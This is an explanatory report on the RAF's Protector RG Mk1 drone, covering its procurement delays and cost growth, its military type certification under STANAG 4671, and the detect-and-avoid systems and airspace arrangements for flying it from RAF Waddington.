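# Protector RG Mk1: buying the RAF's MQ-9B and certifying it to fly in UK airspace

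## Why the RAF is replacing Reaper, and how the purchase ran late

Protector RG Mk1 is a large, armed, uncrewed surveillance aircraft. It is the Royal Air Force's version of the MQ-9B, designed by the American company General Atomics, which also sells it as SkyGuardian and SeaGuardian. RAF crews fly it by satellite link from RAF Waddington in Lincolnshire, even when it is over the Middle East. The RAF's page on the aircraft gives its endurance as more than 40 hours in one place and more than 30 in another. It carries video and infrared cameras and a radar that can image the ground and track moving targets on it. Its planned weapons are the Brimstone missile and the Paveway IV guided bomb.

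Protector replaces Reaper, the earlier MQ-9A from the same company. The RAF flew Reaper over Afghanistan from 2007 and over Iraq and Syria from 2014, according to Drone Wars UK (2026), a group that campaigns against armed drones. Over a war zone, military controllers can keep other aircraft out of the way. In Britain, airliners, light aircraft and gliders share the sky, and the rules of the air rely on each pilot being able, as a last resort, to see other aircraft and turn away. Reaper's pilot could not look out of the aircraft and had no approved equipment to use instead. Reaper also lacked the kind of design certificate that Protector now holds. The RAF describes Protector as the first certified remotely piloted air system. In the UK, Reaper could therefore have flown only in segregated airspace, which other traffic must stay out of while the uncrewed aircraft uses it, often because controllers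 have activated a danger area. That is adequate for an occasional test but poorly suited to routine flying from Lincolnshire, because every flight would exclude other aircraft from the area.

General Atomics started work on the MQ-9B in 2014, with its own money, to overcome both obstacles. According to General Atomics (2020), the aim was an aircraft that meets STANAG 4671, the NATO airworthiness code for large fixed-wing uncrewed aircraft, and has provision for a detect and avoid system, which lets a remote pilot notice other traffic and keep clear of it. In an arms show speech that the Ministry of Defence published, Air Chief Marshal Mike Wigston, then head of the RAF, said Protector would "operate worldwide in unsegregated airspace".

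General Atomics designs and builds the aircraft. The RAF owns the programme, while Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), the Ministry of Defence's buying arm, negotiates with the supplier and is responsible for delivery of the equipment. The National Audit Office's *Improving the performance of major equipment contracts* (2021) describes this split for defence purchases in general. Within DE&S, an Uncrewed Air System team does the work, according to DE&S's *Protector* web page. DE&S is also responsible for the safety of the design, and a named official there, the Type Airworthiness Authority, applies for the aircraft's certificate. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which regulates military aircraft, decides whether to grant it. The civilian regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), decides on changes to the layout of British airspace.

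"Cleared to fly in UK airspace" can mean that an aircraft is airworthy, that it can avoid other traffic, or that it has permission to fly where it is. Each has to be established separately, but headlines such as Drone Wars UK's *RAF's new armed drone given approval to fly freely over UK* blur them. The MAA judged airworthiness when it gave Protector a Military Type Certificate on 29 April 2025. An airworthy aircraft can still collide with a glider. An uncertified aircraft that cannot detect other traffic may fly inside an active danger area if it has a permit, while a certified one with a good radar must still follow the rules of any airspace it crosses.

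### What the RAF ordered, and when

David Cameron, then prime minister, announced Protector in October 2015. Accounts differ on how many aircraft he promised. Drone Wars UK says up to 26, which fits its later description of 16 aircraft with an option on ten more. Jennings (2020), writing for the defence publisher Janes, reported a stated requirement for 20 and an American notice of a proposed sale of 26. The RAF has ordered 16 to replace ten Reapers, which Janes described as nearing the end of their airframe lives.

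The ministry's Investment Approvals Committee approved the programme in June 2016 with a budget limit of £816.2 million. *Protector Programme Accounting Officer Assessment* (Lovegrove, 2019), a letter to Parliament from the ministry's top civil servant, is the best single record of that decision and its aftermath. Officials had compared three options: developing a new aircraft, buying the current model of Reaper, and buying Protector. They chose Protector because it performed better, so fewer aircraft could do the work. Drone Wars UK dates the order to 2016, and the approval led to contracts with industry and the US Air Force, but the contract to manufacture aircraft for the RAF came four years later.

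Under that July 2020 contract, the ministry bought three aircraft for £65 million, with an option on 13 more. *Britain's new Protector drone completes maiden flight* (Chuter, 2020) reported that the price included three ground control stations and that the option was worth about £180 million. A year later the Ministry of Defence announced that it had taken up the option for £195 million, and Janes (2021) added that this included four more ground stations. Together the two orders come to £260 million, or about £16 million per aircraft with a share of the ground stations. That is less than a fifth of the whole-life cost the ministry was reporting by 2024, so most of the argument about Protector's cost is not about the price of the aircraft.

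The first production aircraft flew in California on 25 September 2020, and the ministry expected to take it over in the summer of 2021. During 2021, DE&S still expected the handover by the end of the year. It came in 2022, after two months of acceptance tests that the ministry and General Atomics ran jointly at the company's airfield at El Mirage. The RAF described these as inspections and tests of the hardware against the functional specification and technical requirements. The aircraft received a British military number, PR005, and a UK Military Permit to Fly, which let it operate before the type was certified. It stayed in the United States to train RAF personnel. According to Jennings (2025), in *RAF prepares for Protector entry into service*, the first Protector to reach Waddington arrived in September 2023 and flew from there that November.

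### The deferral of 2017 and the growth in cost

In July 2017, a year after approving the programme, the ministry delayed it by two years. The ministry had planned more equipment than it could afford, and deferring Protector was one way to keep the wider equipment programme within budget over the next few years. Lovegrove's letter gives no technical reason for the delay. The National Audit Office's *The Equipment Plan 2019 to 2029* (2020) still shows forecast costs exceeding the budget by £2.5 billion in 2021–22 alone.

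The saving was temporary and the cost was not. Lovegrove reported that the programme had grown by £325.6 million over the approved limit, close to 40%, and broke the sum down:

| Cause of growth, 2016 to 2019 | £ million |
|---|---|
| The two-year delay | 186.8 |
| A different main sensor, to avoid early obsolescence | 64.6 |
| Exchange rates and accounting adjustments | 50.8 |
| Programme costs identified before the delay | 23.4 |

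The deferral alone therefore added £187 million, more than half of the cost growth to that date and nearly a quarter of the original budget. Keeping Reaper in service in the meantime cost defence a further £50 million, according to the National Audit Office, for a total of about £237 million. Lovegrove did not say how much spending the deferral moved out of the tight years, so what the ministry got in return can't be worked out from his letter.

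Lovegrove judged that the purchase was still value for money despite the delay, but the National Audit Office cited the same deferral as an example of a decision that reduced value for money. The auditors' view is more convincing. Their 2021 study of major equipment contracts examined eight programmes whose actual or likely breaches of cost or schedule the ministry had reported to Parliament in this way. The ministry had not stated for any of the eight that value for money had suffered, so its assurance here is weak evidence.

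The deferral, which often gets the blame, explains only part of Protector's cost increase. The cost had already risen by 74% between the first estimate and approval, before the deferral, according to Shephard's *NAO report exposes Protector cost increases and delays*. In its major-projects data for March 2021, the Ministry of Defence raised the whole-life cost again, from £1,156 million to £1,347 million, citing exchange rates, a longer delivery phase and the inclusion of detect and avoid, the equipment for avoiding other aircraft. The RAF wanted Protector largely because it could share airspace, yet this equipment entered the budget some years after approval. As late as January 2020 the ministry had not decided whether to buy the air-to-air radar, according to Defense News' *British defence ministry reveals why a drone program now costs 245m extra* (2020), whose headline figure the outlet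 later corrected to £325 million.

By March 2024 the cost had reached £1,463 million, up from £1,345 million a year earlier, and the Ministry of Defence said exchange rates were a significant factor. The cost had grown by about £647 million from £816.2 million in 2016, and the deferral accounts for somewhat less than a third of that growth. Janes attributed a 65% overrun to the budget crisis and the delay it caused, while a ministry spokesman quoted by Forces News blamed the delay and the new sensor. Both explanations leave out a good deal. Drone Wars UK starts from a lower figure, £704 million, which makes the cost appear to double, but the approval figure in Lovegrove's letter is a more reliable starting point. Some of the extra money also paid for a longer service life. The planned retirement date moved from 2035 to 2038 while the totals were rising, and the 2024 entry describes a capability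 lasting to 2040.

### Forecasts of entry into service

Protector was first meant to be flying with the RAF in 2018, according to *NAO Questions UK's Protector UAV Value For Money* (UAS Vision, 2021), a trade site's repost of the auditors' findings. By the time of approval, the date was July 2021, a defence minister told Parliament in a written answer (Chalk, 2022, *Defence Equipment*). In November 2023, with the first aircraft at Waddington, the RAF's programme director was looking forward to entry into service in late 2024 (Jennings, 2023).

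| Date of forecast | Expected in service | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First plan | 2018 | UAS Vision |
| June 2016, at approval | July 2021 | Chalk |
| November 2019 | November 2023 | Lovegrove |
| July 2021 | Mid-2024 | Ministry of Defence |
| November 2023 | Late 2024 | Jennings |
| February 2025 | Later in 2025 | Jennings |
| What happened | June 2025 | Drone Wars UK |

The first three years of delay came before any production contract, and these records contain no specific cause for them. The ministry chose 24 of the 28 months of delay between July 2021 and November 2023, for budget reasons. The causes of the remaining 19 months, from November 2023 to June 2025, are harder to separate.

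Certification probably contributed to the delay. The RAF had expected the certificate in 2024, but the MAA issued it at the end of April 2025. The aircraft entered service within about two months, which suggests that certification was the last step holding it up. The National Audit Office's 2021 study also found that, across the programmes it examined, suppliers repeatedly struggled to produce safety cases that would satisfy the military regulators. Other work was also running late. Lovegrove had named the supply of trained crews as the biggest risk to the November 2023 date. In its data for March 2024, the ministry reported significant challenges with equipment, infrastructure and information systems, and expected to spend 31% less than that year's budget, mainly because work had slipped. It did not publish how much each cause contributed to the 19-month delay, so attributing all of it to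 engineering, or all of it to the regulator, would be a guess.

The ministry has used the same date for two different milestones. Lovegrove's letter gave November 2023 as the date for initial operating capability, when a first usable part of the whole force, with its crews and support, would be ready. In December 2022, Chalk gave the same month as the in-service date, although the ministry had publicly moved entry into service to mid-2024 well before then. Four Protectors entered service in June 2025, but initial operating capability, due that year, was still outstanding when the UK Defence Journal reported a minister's answer in January 2026. Protector entered service almost four years later than planned at approval, and the delay is longer if measured by initial operating capability.

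The government's delivery ratings are less informative than their colours suggest, because Protector was rated Red largely for lack of approved dates to judge it against. It was Amber in Lovegrove's letter, Amber/Red in March 2021 (with the reason withheld on defence grounds), Amber again in March 2023 and Red in March 2024. The ministry attributed the Red rating to a delay in approving new milestones for the programme. In a ministerial answer in February 2025, *Unmanned Air Systems*, Eagle (2025) linked the delay to the Strategic Defence Review, a wider study of defence policy, and added that no cost increases were anticipated. By September, Pollard (2025), in *Unmanned Air Systems*, had told Parliament that approval would now have to wait for the Defence Investment Plan instead.

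NISTA (2026), the government body that now oversees major projects, defines such a rating as the likelihood that a project will meet its objectives on time and within budget, and stresses that Red does not mean failure. The rating does not measure whether the aircraft is safe, and neither do budgets or milestone dates. Those can show that the ministry paid £187 million for a delay it chose, but not how thoroughly the wing was tested. The evidence on safety is in the certification work.

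### How many aircraft the RAF has

Published counts of the fleet seem to contradict each other. General Atomics said in May 2025 that it had delivered ten of the 16 aircraft. In June 2026, the ministry told Drone Wars UK that it had received nine. Press reports in November 2026 gave the number as 11.

The last of these is easy to explain. In Shephard's *RAF Protector fleet grows as UK maritime surveillance role takes shape*, an RAF spokesperson said that nine aircraft had been delivered to Waddington and that two more were on the British military register, due for delivery by the end of 2026. That makes 11 aircraft, of which only nine had arrived. "Delivered to Waddington" does not mean that all nine were kept there, since in June the ministry had said its nine were split between Waddington and a base overseas.

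General Atomics probably reached its figure of ten by counting aircraft as delivered once the ministry owned them, even if they were still in America. The ministry took ownership of PR005 in California and the aircraft stayed in the country, so the company could fairly count it as delivered before Waddington had received any. In February 2025 Jennings found four Protectors at Waddington and three more on test duties in the United States. An increase from those seven to ten in May is plausible if the company included the aircraft in America, though it published no list that would prove it. If it did include them, the number in British ownership rose only from ten to 11 over the next 18 months. The RAF expects the last of the 16 in 2027.

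## What the type certificate tested: design, analysis and ground tests

The certificate of 29 April 2025 is the MAA's judgement on Protector's design. *UK Certifies Protector As First of Its Kind Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2025), an announcement by General Atomics' aircraft company, GA-ASI, attributes the certificate to "rigorous compliance with STANAG 4671" and calls the company the first maker of large uncrewed aircraft to earn one that way. The evidence behind the certificate is not public, but the STANAG 4671 airworthiness code and the MAA's rules for applying it are public and show the requirements the design had to meet.

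NATO's *STANAG 4671* applies to fixed-wing military uncrewed aircraft with a maximum take-off weight between 150 and 20,000 kg that are meant to fly regularly outside segregated airspace. NATO derived it from CS-23, the European civil code for light aeroplanes, and kept the civil paragraph numbers so that engineers can compare the two. NATO removed rules that did not apply to uncrewed aircraft and added two new parts, on the data link and the control station. Any equipment essential to continued safe flight and landing counts as part of the aircraft system, including equipment on the ground in Lincolnshire, so engineers have to analyse a failed link as they would a jammed rudder.

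If one NATO country finds that an aircraft complies with the code, others that have ratified the agreement should give it "streamlined approval" to fly in their airspace, as far as airworthiness is concerned.

### How much risk the code accepts

The safety logic is in paragraph 1309 and its guidance. Codes for crewed aircraft treat any crash as catastrophic because it is likely to kill those on board. An uncrewed aircraft can crash in an empty field and hurt nobody, so NATO redefined the severity classes by the danger to people on the ground.

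| Severity | Worst credible outcome |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Uncontrolled flight or an uncontrolled crash that could kill someone |
| Hazardous | A forced landing or a controlled end to the flight that may destroy the aircraft, with no death reasonably expected |
| Major | An emergency landing at a site chosen in advance, with no serious injury reasonably expected |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew |

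A fifth class covers failures with no effect on safety. Harm to the remote crew or ground staff counts separately, so a fault that could electrocute a technician is catastrophic even if the aircraft is not flying.

Under these definitions, the same fault can fall into different classes depending on where it happens. If Protector's only engine stops over moorland and the aircraft glides under control to open ground, the failure is classed as hazardous. Over a large city, with no open ground within gliding distance, it would be unreasonable to expect a landing without deaths. A designer therefore has to prove more to get clearance to fly over towns than to fly around them.

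The code then sets five probability bands. The last column below applies them to an assumed fleet of 16 aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year, or 16,000 hours a year in total.

| Band | Probability per flight hour | Expected events in 16,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely improbable | Below 10^-6 | Fewer than one in 62 years |
| Extremely remote | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | One in 62 years to one in 6 years |
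| Remote | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | One in 6 years to 1.6 a year |
| Probable | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 1.6 to 16 a year |
| Frequent | Above 10^-3 | More than 16 a year |

Each failure condition has its own probability limit, which is stricter the worse the outcome. In addition, no single failure may have a catastrophic effect, however unlikely the designer thinks it is. NATO allows exceptions for certain cases, such as an engine failure during a short period of risk or some mechanical failures, if the designer can reasonably show that they are extremely improbable. An aircraft with one engine and one propeller is likely to need some of these exceptions.

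If a design cannot meet the individual targets with current technology, the designer may, exceptionally, show instead that all catastrophic failure conditions together occur no more than once in 100,000 flight hours (10^-5 per hour), using well-proven methods of design and construction. For the assumed fleet, flying 16,000 hours a year, that limit means at most 0.16 expected events a year, or about one every six years. These events are uncontrolled crashes that could kill someone, though many would come down on empty land or in the sea.

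A design that uses the fallback might be at least as safe overall as one that only just meets every individual target. A complex aircraft can easily have ten separate catastrophic failure conditions, and ten with a probability of 10^-6 per hour each also add up to 10^-5 per hour. If a design can't meet even the fallback, the regulator may still certify it case by case, either by restricting where it flies or by accepting an argument about the risk to people below, based on, for example, the aircraft's weight and energy at impact.

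The targets mostly cover equipment failures. The code covers airframe strength through separate rules on loads and fatigue, and it excludes collisions with other traffic. So neither figure is a forecast of Protector's accident rate.

Failure rates are of little use for software, which does not wear out. The airworthiness code sets how rigorously a company must develop software, using a civil aviation scale that runs from A, the strictest level, to E. Software that could cause a catastrophe through a single error needs level B. If two or more independent and dissimilar portions would have to fail together to cause one, the overall system stays at level B, but each portion may be developed to level C.

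These figures come from Edition 1, which NATO issued in September 2009, but General Atomics designed Protector to meet Edition 2. NATO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements* (2017) is probably Edition 2, judging by its date. Its published scope has the same 16 exclusions as Edition 1 but does not include the probability targets, which Edition 2 may have changed. The worked example therefore shows the scale of risk that NATO first accepted, but the MAA may have applied a different number to Protector.

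Whichever edition applies, the targets have had little testing in service. Australia's military regulator, the Defence Aviation Safety Authority, accepts Edition 3 as a starting point for certification, with additions of its own. Its *Certified Category UAS* noted that, as of about 2021, designers and regulators had not used the code much, so it lacked a proven safety record. The code has a sound basis in CS-23 and has had years of expert review, but Protector is one of the first aircraft whose flying hours will show whether the code's assumptions hold.

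### How the MAA checks a design

The Military Aviation Authority (MAA)'s *Manual of Military Air System Certification (MMAC)* divides certification into six phases, some of which may overlap. The applicant is the Type Airworthiness Authority, who for Protector was Group Captain Neil Venables at DE&S. The details below come from Issue 3 of the manual, which the MAA replaced on 31 May 2024, late in Protector's certification. The regulation behind the manual, *RA 5810*, kept the same six phases in the issue published with the new manual.

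| Phase | The Type Airworthiness Authority | The MAA |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Organisational approvals | Shows that the designer holds a suitable approval and arranges independent evaluation and audit | Checks the approvals |
| 2. Certification basis | Proposes the list of requirements that the design must meet | Agrees the list and every change to it |
| 3. Certification programme | Proposes a schedule and a way to prove each requirement | Agrees the programme and its own part in the checking |
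| 4. Demonstration of compliance | Submits the evidence, with an argument that the design complies | Witnesses tests or reviews documents, as agreed |
| 5. Report and certificate | Resolves the MAA's findings and submits recommendations for Release to Service | Reports on the evidence, audits the recommendations and issues the certificate |
| 6. Post-certification work | Completes outstanding actions and applies for approval of major changes | Monitors the design during its service life |

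The second phase sets the list of requirements, which largely determines what a certificate means. The default is a British code, Defence Standard 00-970, and an applicant who prefers another has to show that it gives a comparable level of safety. If no existing code covers a feature, the MAA can agree special conditions. Applicants normally use the edition in force on the date of application, but may justify an earlier one. An aircraft can therefore be certified in 2025 against Edition 2, even though NATO published a newer version in April 2019. The agreed list is valid for five years from the application. After that, the applicant has to review it against current standards for any shortfall, so delays can add certification work.

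In the third phase the applicant chooses how to prove each requirement. The manual lists ten methods, including statements of compliance, calculation, laboratory tests, simulation and flight tests. The MAA checks only some of the results itself, and looks most closely where a design is novel, complex or critical to safety, or where it has less confidence in the organisations involved. Depending on the item, it may send someone to watch the test, read the report, or only confirm that the applicant has included the requirement. Much of the assurance therefore depends on the designer's internal checks and on the independent evaluators that the applicant appoints.

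The evidence goes to the MAA as a structured case that sets out claims about the design, the argument for them and the supporting documents. The case comes with a signed statement from the Type Airworthiness Authority that the design complies and that no known feature makes it unsafe for its intended use.

An aircraft can receive a full certificate without meeting every paragraph of STANAG 4671 as written, and few large designs meet every requirement exactly. If a design falls short, the applicant can argue that a backup system, an extra inspection, a limit on how the RAF flies the aircraft or some other measure compensates. If the remedy depends on the operator, the senior officer accountable for risk to life in that flying must accept it. The MAA may then record an equivalent level of safety, sometimes with a time limit. It can also grant a deviation where other means satisfy the essential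 airworthiness requirements. If the applicant still has not fully shown compliance but the MAA judges the aircraft safe enough for its intended use, the MAA issues a restricted certificate.

The manual also helps to explain why certification dates slip. Its shortest timetable allows four months between submission of the full case and the certificate, and another two weeks to Release to Service. On that timetable, DE&S would have submitted Protector's full case by the end of December 2024 at the latest. To get a certificate in 2024, as the RAF had expected, it would have needed to submit everything by the end of August. Applicants can send evidence in batches to find problems early, but specialists at the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) work on several aircraft at once and plan their time around agreed milestones. The MAA says that missing a milestone even slightly can cause a disproportionate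 delay, because its staff are by then committed elsewhere. It strongly recommends schedules with room for rework. A missed milestone may have added to Protector's delay, though the manual does not show that it did.

As well as the certificate, the RAF needs a Release to Service before it can fly the aircraft in service. A separate authority issues this release after certification. It sets the limits for service flying, including speed, weight, altitude, wind and kinds of operation. The Type Airworthiness Authority recommends what the release should contain, and the MAA audits those recommendations before granting the certificate. Any restrictions on the certificate must be repeated word for word in the release. Two aircraft with equally good certificates can have very different permissions, and a limit that matters to people living near an airfield may appear only in the Release to Service.

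### The evidence General Atomics describes

GA-ASI has published only a short account of its evidence. It says the effort took 11 years and cost more than $500 million, and that the technical data runs to over 140,000 pages. These figures indicate how extensive the work was, but the tests are more informative about how the aircraft performed.

Engineers loaded a complete airframe to its ultimate flight and ground loads, normally one and a half times the greatest loads expected in service, to check its safety margin. They then ran a full-scale fatigue test, which repeatedly applies the smaller loads of everyday flying to find where cracks start. The test covered 120,000 flight hours, or three lifetimes of 40,000 hours, because apparently identical airframes can crack at quite different times. At the 1,000 hours a year assumed earlier, an aircraft would take 40 years to use up one lifetime,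 long after the RAF plans to retire it. Fatigue is therefore unlikely to limit Protector's service, provided that the RAF flies it roughly as the designers assumed. For this reason, STANAG 4671 ties certification to a stated pattern of use, and new kinds of mission may require the aircraft to be certified again.

The company also tested for bird strike and hail, ran environmental tests on components and systems, and used three aircraft for flight testing. It fitted lightning protection, fire protection and anti-icing systems, which it says other large uncrewed aircraft lack. Ice and lightning are concerns on long flights from Lincolnshire because the crew can't always wait for better weather.

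General Atomics developed the flight-critical software to the civil standard and kept it strictly separate from the mission software, which runs equipment such as the sensors. If the separation works, a fault in a camera program cannot disable the flight controls, and the RAF can change that program without having to show again that the whole aircraft is safe to fly. A related rule in STANAG 4671 allows certification of an aircraft with special military modes, such as arming and releasing a weapon, as long as those modes do not reduce safety while they are inactive.

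All of this is the maker's description of its own work. The announcement lists the tests but not their results, so an outsider can't tell how much margin the wing had, what broke during testing or which requirements needed a compensating measure. *Protector receives Military Type Certification ahead of entry into UK service* (Jennings, 2025) repeats the same claims and attributes them to the company. The certificate is a better reason for confidence, because the MAA could examine the underlying data before issuing it. Since the MAA's approach is selective, the certificate shows that it was satisfied with the case as a whole, but not that it repeated the tests or read all 140,000 pages.

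Neither the announcement nor Jennings mentions any limits or conditions, and both call the certificate a Military Type Certificate, without the word "restricted". This suggests that Protector received the full version, but a manufacturer's press release is unlikely to list compensating measures, so the omission doesn't rule them out.

### What the code leaves out

STANAG 4671 excludes several of the risks that people most associate with military drones. It does not cover how an uncrewed aircraft avoids other aircraft. If the designer installs a detect and avoid system, the code requires it, like other equipment, to work as intended and not endanger the aircraft, but sets no standard for how well it must keep the aircraft clear of others, such as gliders.

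The code also excludes the security of the control station and deliberate interference with the data link, such as jamming or imitating the signal, which falls under other rules. Engineers do have to consider accidental loss of the link, and the guidance suggests responses such as an automatic return home, a holding pattern or a flight to a preselected safe site. The code does not cover the carriage and release of weapons or the training and competence of the crew. NATO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)* (2019) kept all of these exclusions and added cybersecurity to them.

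The code also excludes flight that the crew cannot predict. It covers an automatic landing, because the crew knows what the aircraft will do, but would not cover software that chose its own route in ways the crew could not foresee. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), a notice issued in October, six months after Protector's certificate, addresses part of this gap. It covers artificial intelligence that can affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. The MAA does not ban such software, but applicants must agree with the regulator how they will show that it is safe. For early uses, the MAA recommends a model that stops learning before installation, and suggests adding conventional software to keep the system's behaviour within bounds. Systems that keep adapting in flight would bring "significant certification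 challenges". The notice would matter to Protector if a later upgrade put artificial intelligence in its flight controls.

NATO expected national regulators to deal with the excluded subjects separately, and the MAA can add its own requirements to a certification basis, so Protector's certificate may cover more than STANAG 4671 does. It certainly covers the engine and propeller, for which the Australian regulator considers the code insufficient on its own. General Atomics advertises compliance with the code, but that compliance is not evidence about any of the excluded risks.

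GA-ASI's statement that Protector is "safe to operate without geographic restrictions, including over populous areas" is reasonable as a claim about people on the ground. The code is built around the chance that a failing aircraft kills someone below, and the MAA accepted the evidence for Protector. The statement does not cover the occupants of other aircraft. Linden Blue, the company's chief executive, went further in the same announcement and said that the certificate "will open civil airspace" to its customers. If he meant that the certificate is enough, this contradicts the 2019 edition of the code, where NATO notes that the code does not identify all the requirements for access to airspace.

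## Flight trials, collision avoidance and the airspace around RAF Waddington

STANAG 4671 does not cover collision avoidance, so where Protector can fly among other aircraft depends on the MAA's Regulatory Article 2320. Under that article, a military uncrewed aircraft flying beyond its pilot's sight in the UK must either carry an approved detect and avoid system that lets it obey the rules of the air in that class of airspace, or stay in segregated airspace. The Ministry of Defence applied this rule to Protector in *Enabling RPAS and RAF Aerobatic Team Operations Out of RAF Waddington* (2023), its final submission to the CAA for new airspace.

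| Class | Who keeps aircraft apart | Ministry's 2023 assumption for Protector |
|---|---|---|
| A | Controllers separate all aircraft, and everyone flies on instruments | Can use it |
| C | Controllers separate instrument flights from all other traffic | Can use it |
| D | Controllers clear every aircraft to enter, but do not separate instrument flights from visual ones | Not included |
| E | Visual flights can enter without clearance | Not included |
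| G | Pilots look out for each other, and many need no radio or clearance | Needs segregation |

RAF Waddington lies entirely in class G airspace, which is uncontrolled. Class A starts at about 12,500 feet over part of the area around the base, and elsewhere class G continues up to class C at about 19,500 feet. Protector therefore has to cross class G at the start and end of every flight.

### How detect and avoid works on the MQ-9B

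General Atomics' detect and avoid system for the MQ-9B works in several steps. The easiest aircraft to detect are those that transmit information about themselves. The system interrogates other aircraft's transponders by radio, and they reply with the aircraft's identity and height. It also receives the positions that many aircraft calculate by satellite navigation and broadcast using what the Civil Aviation Authority calls Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B).

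Gliders, paragliders and some light aircraft may have neither device, so the system needs an air-to-air radar to find them. Small aircraft made of fabric or glass fibre are hard to detect because they reflect little radar energy. At an online meeting in February 2021, the General Aviation Alliance, which represents recreational flyers, asked how the radar had performed against such aircraft. The Royal Air Force's *ACP-2020-100 Summary of Webex Engagement Meeting held 9 Feb 21* (2021) records the reply. NASA had tested the radar on Ikhana, its own version of the aircraft, and had tracked small intruders as defined in DO-366, the American standard for such radars. For gliders and paragliders, which worried the Alliance most, the reply relied on analysis by the maker, General Atomics, that the radar would detect them, and not on a test against a paraglider. The American regulator had accepted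 that analysis, but the CAA had asked for more information.

A computer then combines the sensor reports into a track for each aircraft and projects it forward. The main published performance standard is DO-365, which the American standards body RTCA first issued in 2017. For flight away from airports, two aircraft are no longer "well clear" of each other when all of these conditions hold:

- On their present courses, they would pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally.
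- Their heights differ by 450 feet or less.
- The time measure below is 35 seconds or less.

The time measure is (r² − D²) ÷ (r × c), where r is the horizontal distance between the aircraft, c is the speed at which that distance is shrinking and D is 4,000 feet. It counts as zero once the aircraft are within 4,000 feet. It is a little shorter than r ÷ c, so that two aircraft closing slowly still trigger it.

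If Protector, flying at 180 knots, meets a light aircraft head-on at 100 knots, they close at 280 knots, or about 473 feet per second, and are no longer well clear once they are about 2.9 nautical miles apart. Under DO-365, the remote pilot should get a first alert about 55 seconds before that point, with time to agree a turn with air traffic control, and an urgent warning about 25 seconds before it. The radar must therefore have a reliable track of the light aircraft by the time it is about seven nautical miles away.

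The pilot sees the alert on a screen in the ground control station and sends a command to turn, climb or descend over the satellite link. If the command comes too late, a collision avoidance system can issue a last-moment instruction to climb or descend. The type airliners carry works only if the other aircraft has a working transponder. On an uncrewed aircraft, the autopilot can follow the instruction without waiting for the pilot.

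If the data link is lost, the aircraft's sensors still work, but the pilot in Lincolnshire cannot receive their alerts or send commands. The aircraft follows a route programmed for that emergency. Controllers can still track it by its transponder and move other traffic out of the way. A glider without a transponder would be protected only if Protector's radar can trigger an automatic manoeuvre, and the ministry has not said publicly whether it can.

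### What British Protectors carry

Official statements about Protector's detect and avoid (DAA) system have changed several times. In July 2020, General Atomics described the MQ-9B only as "provisioned" for the system, which left open whether the RAF had bought it. In February 2021, the RAF told local pilots that SkyGuardian had DAA but that Protector would not have it on entering service. Five months later, the minister James Heappey told Parliament that Protector would be "built and certified" against international DAA standards (Ministry of Defence, *Unmanned Air Vehicles*, 2021). By April 2023, the Ministry of Defence expected "a limited DAA capability only" at entry into service, with full capability to follow.

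The limited version may consist of the transponder and broadcast equipment without the radar. That would fit the ministry's long indecision over buying the radar and its plan to use only airspace where controllers know about the other traffic. This is an inference, though, and public sources do not establish which sensors British Protectors carry or when the full system will arrive.

### The flights of 2021 to 2025

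The fullest British trial of detect and avoid used the manufacturer's aircraft, SkyGuardian. GATCO (2021), the air traffic controllers' guild, gave 20 August 2021 as the date of its first activity at Waddington, around 10 September for its move to RAF Lossiemouth in Scotland, and 15 October as the planned end of the visit. In the United States, operators could rely on the aircraft's detect and avoid system below 3,000 feet only if observers also watched the sky. The Royal Air Force judged this unsuitable for British weather and asked for temporary danger areas up to that height instead. It also proposed a second layer up to about 10,000 feet, in case the CAA would not let operators rely on the system there.

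The 2021 flights therefore used segregated airspace near the bases and shared airspace beyond it, with controllers providing a service. One stated purpose was to copy Protector's climbs and descents to see whether the danger areas planned for it were large enough. The Ministry of Defence's final options appraisal (2023) for the permanent airspace reported no adverse comments about noise from the visit, but gave no results for detect and avoid. A flight under air traffic control tests whether the aircraft can avoid an unannounced glider only if the trial includes one.

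In *CAA opens UK skies to military drones* (2021), Drone Wars UK complained that the CAA had released nothing about how it decided to allow flights that relied on this technology. A CAA spokesperson, quoted in The Consultation Institute's *New military drone flight criticised over lack of consultation*, answered that SkyGuardian would be under air traffic control. The temporary areas would also exclude other aircraft unless they and SkyGuardian could "sense and avoid each other". The spokesperson's answer explains the protection around the bases, but not the evidence that satisfied the CAA elsewhere.

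An RAF Protector first flew in the UK in November 2023, in segregated airspace. The ministry wanted to fly before the permanent danger areas were ready, so the CAA approved a temporary danger area at Waddington. This was available for 21 days from 9 November, according to a ministry notice in Salisbury CND's *The CAA has approved the ACP-2023-003* (2023). The flight stayed within the base. The ministry told Jennings (2023) that until Protector was certified, it could fly only in segregated airspace, at Waddington or elsewhere. The flight showed that the RAF could operate the aircraft from its home base, but did not test whether it could avoid other traffic.

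Protector made more short flights around Waddington from February 2025. The Aviationist's *Protector RG1 Completes UK Certification Enabling Flights Outside of Restricted Airspace* (2025) uses flight-tracking data to describe the two longest. On 7 May, a Protector climbed above 10,000 feet and circled near the base. The next day, one flew at 21,000 feet to RAF Marham in Norfolk, landed, and returned. Marham is Protector's nominated diversion airfield, according to Drone Wars UK, so the flight showed that Protector could use its main alternative to Waddington.

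At 21,000 feet the aircraft was in controlled class C airspace, and other traffic stayed well clear. The MAA had issued the certificate on 29 April, nine days before the flight, although The Aviationist attributed the separation to the lack of one. Controllers may have been separating traffic as they normally do in class C, or the RAF may have asked for extra room. Either way, Protector did not have to detect and avoid other aircraft by itself.

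### Why the ministry asked for danger areas

The ministry opened its case for permanent airspace at Waddington, ACP-2019-18, in March 2019. It argued that it could not train Protector crews in live flying in the UK without segregated airspace, and that the other bases it had assessed were unsuitable because of existing operations, airspace or runways.

In 2021 the RAF's decision to move its display team, the Red Arrows, from Scampton to Waddington complicated the case. The RAF was selling Scampton, and the team might lose its practice area, a restricted zone called EG R313. The Red Arrows fly at about 360 knots and down to 100 feet, and most of the pilots watch the leader instead of looking out for other traffic. The ministry and the CAA agreed to combine the two requests so that one piece of airspace could serve both.

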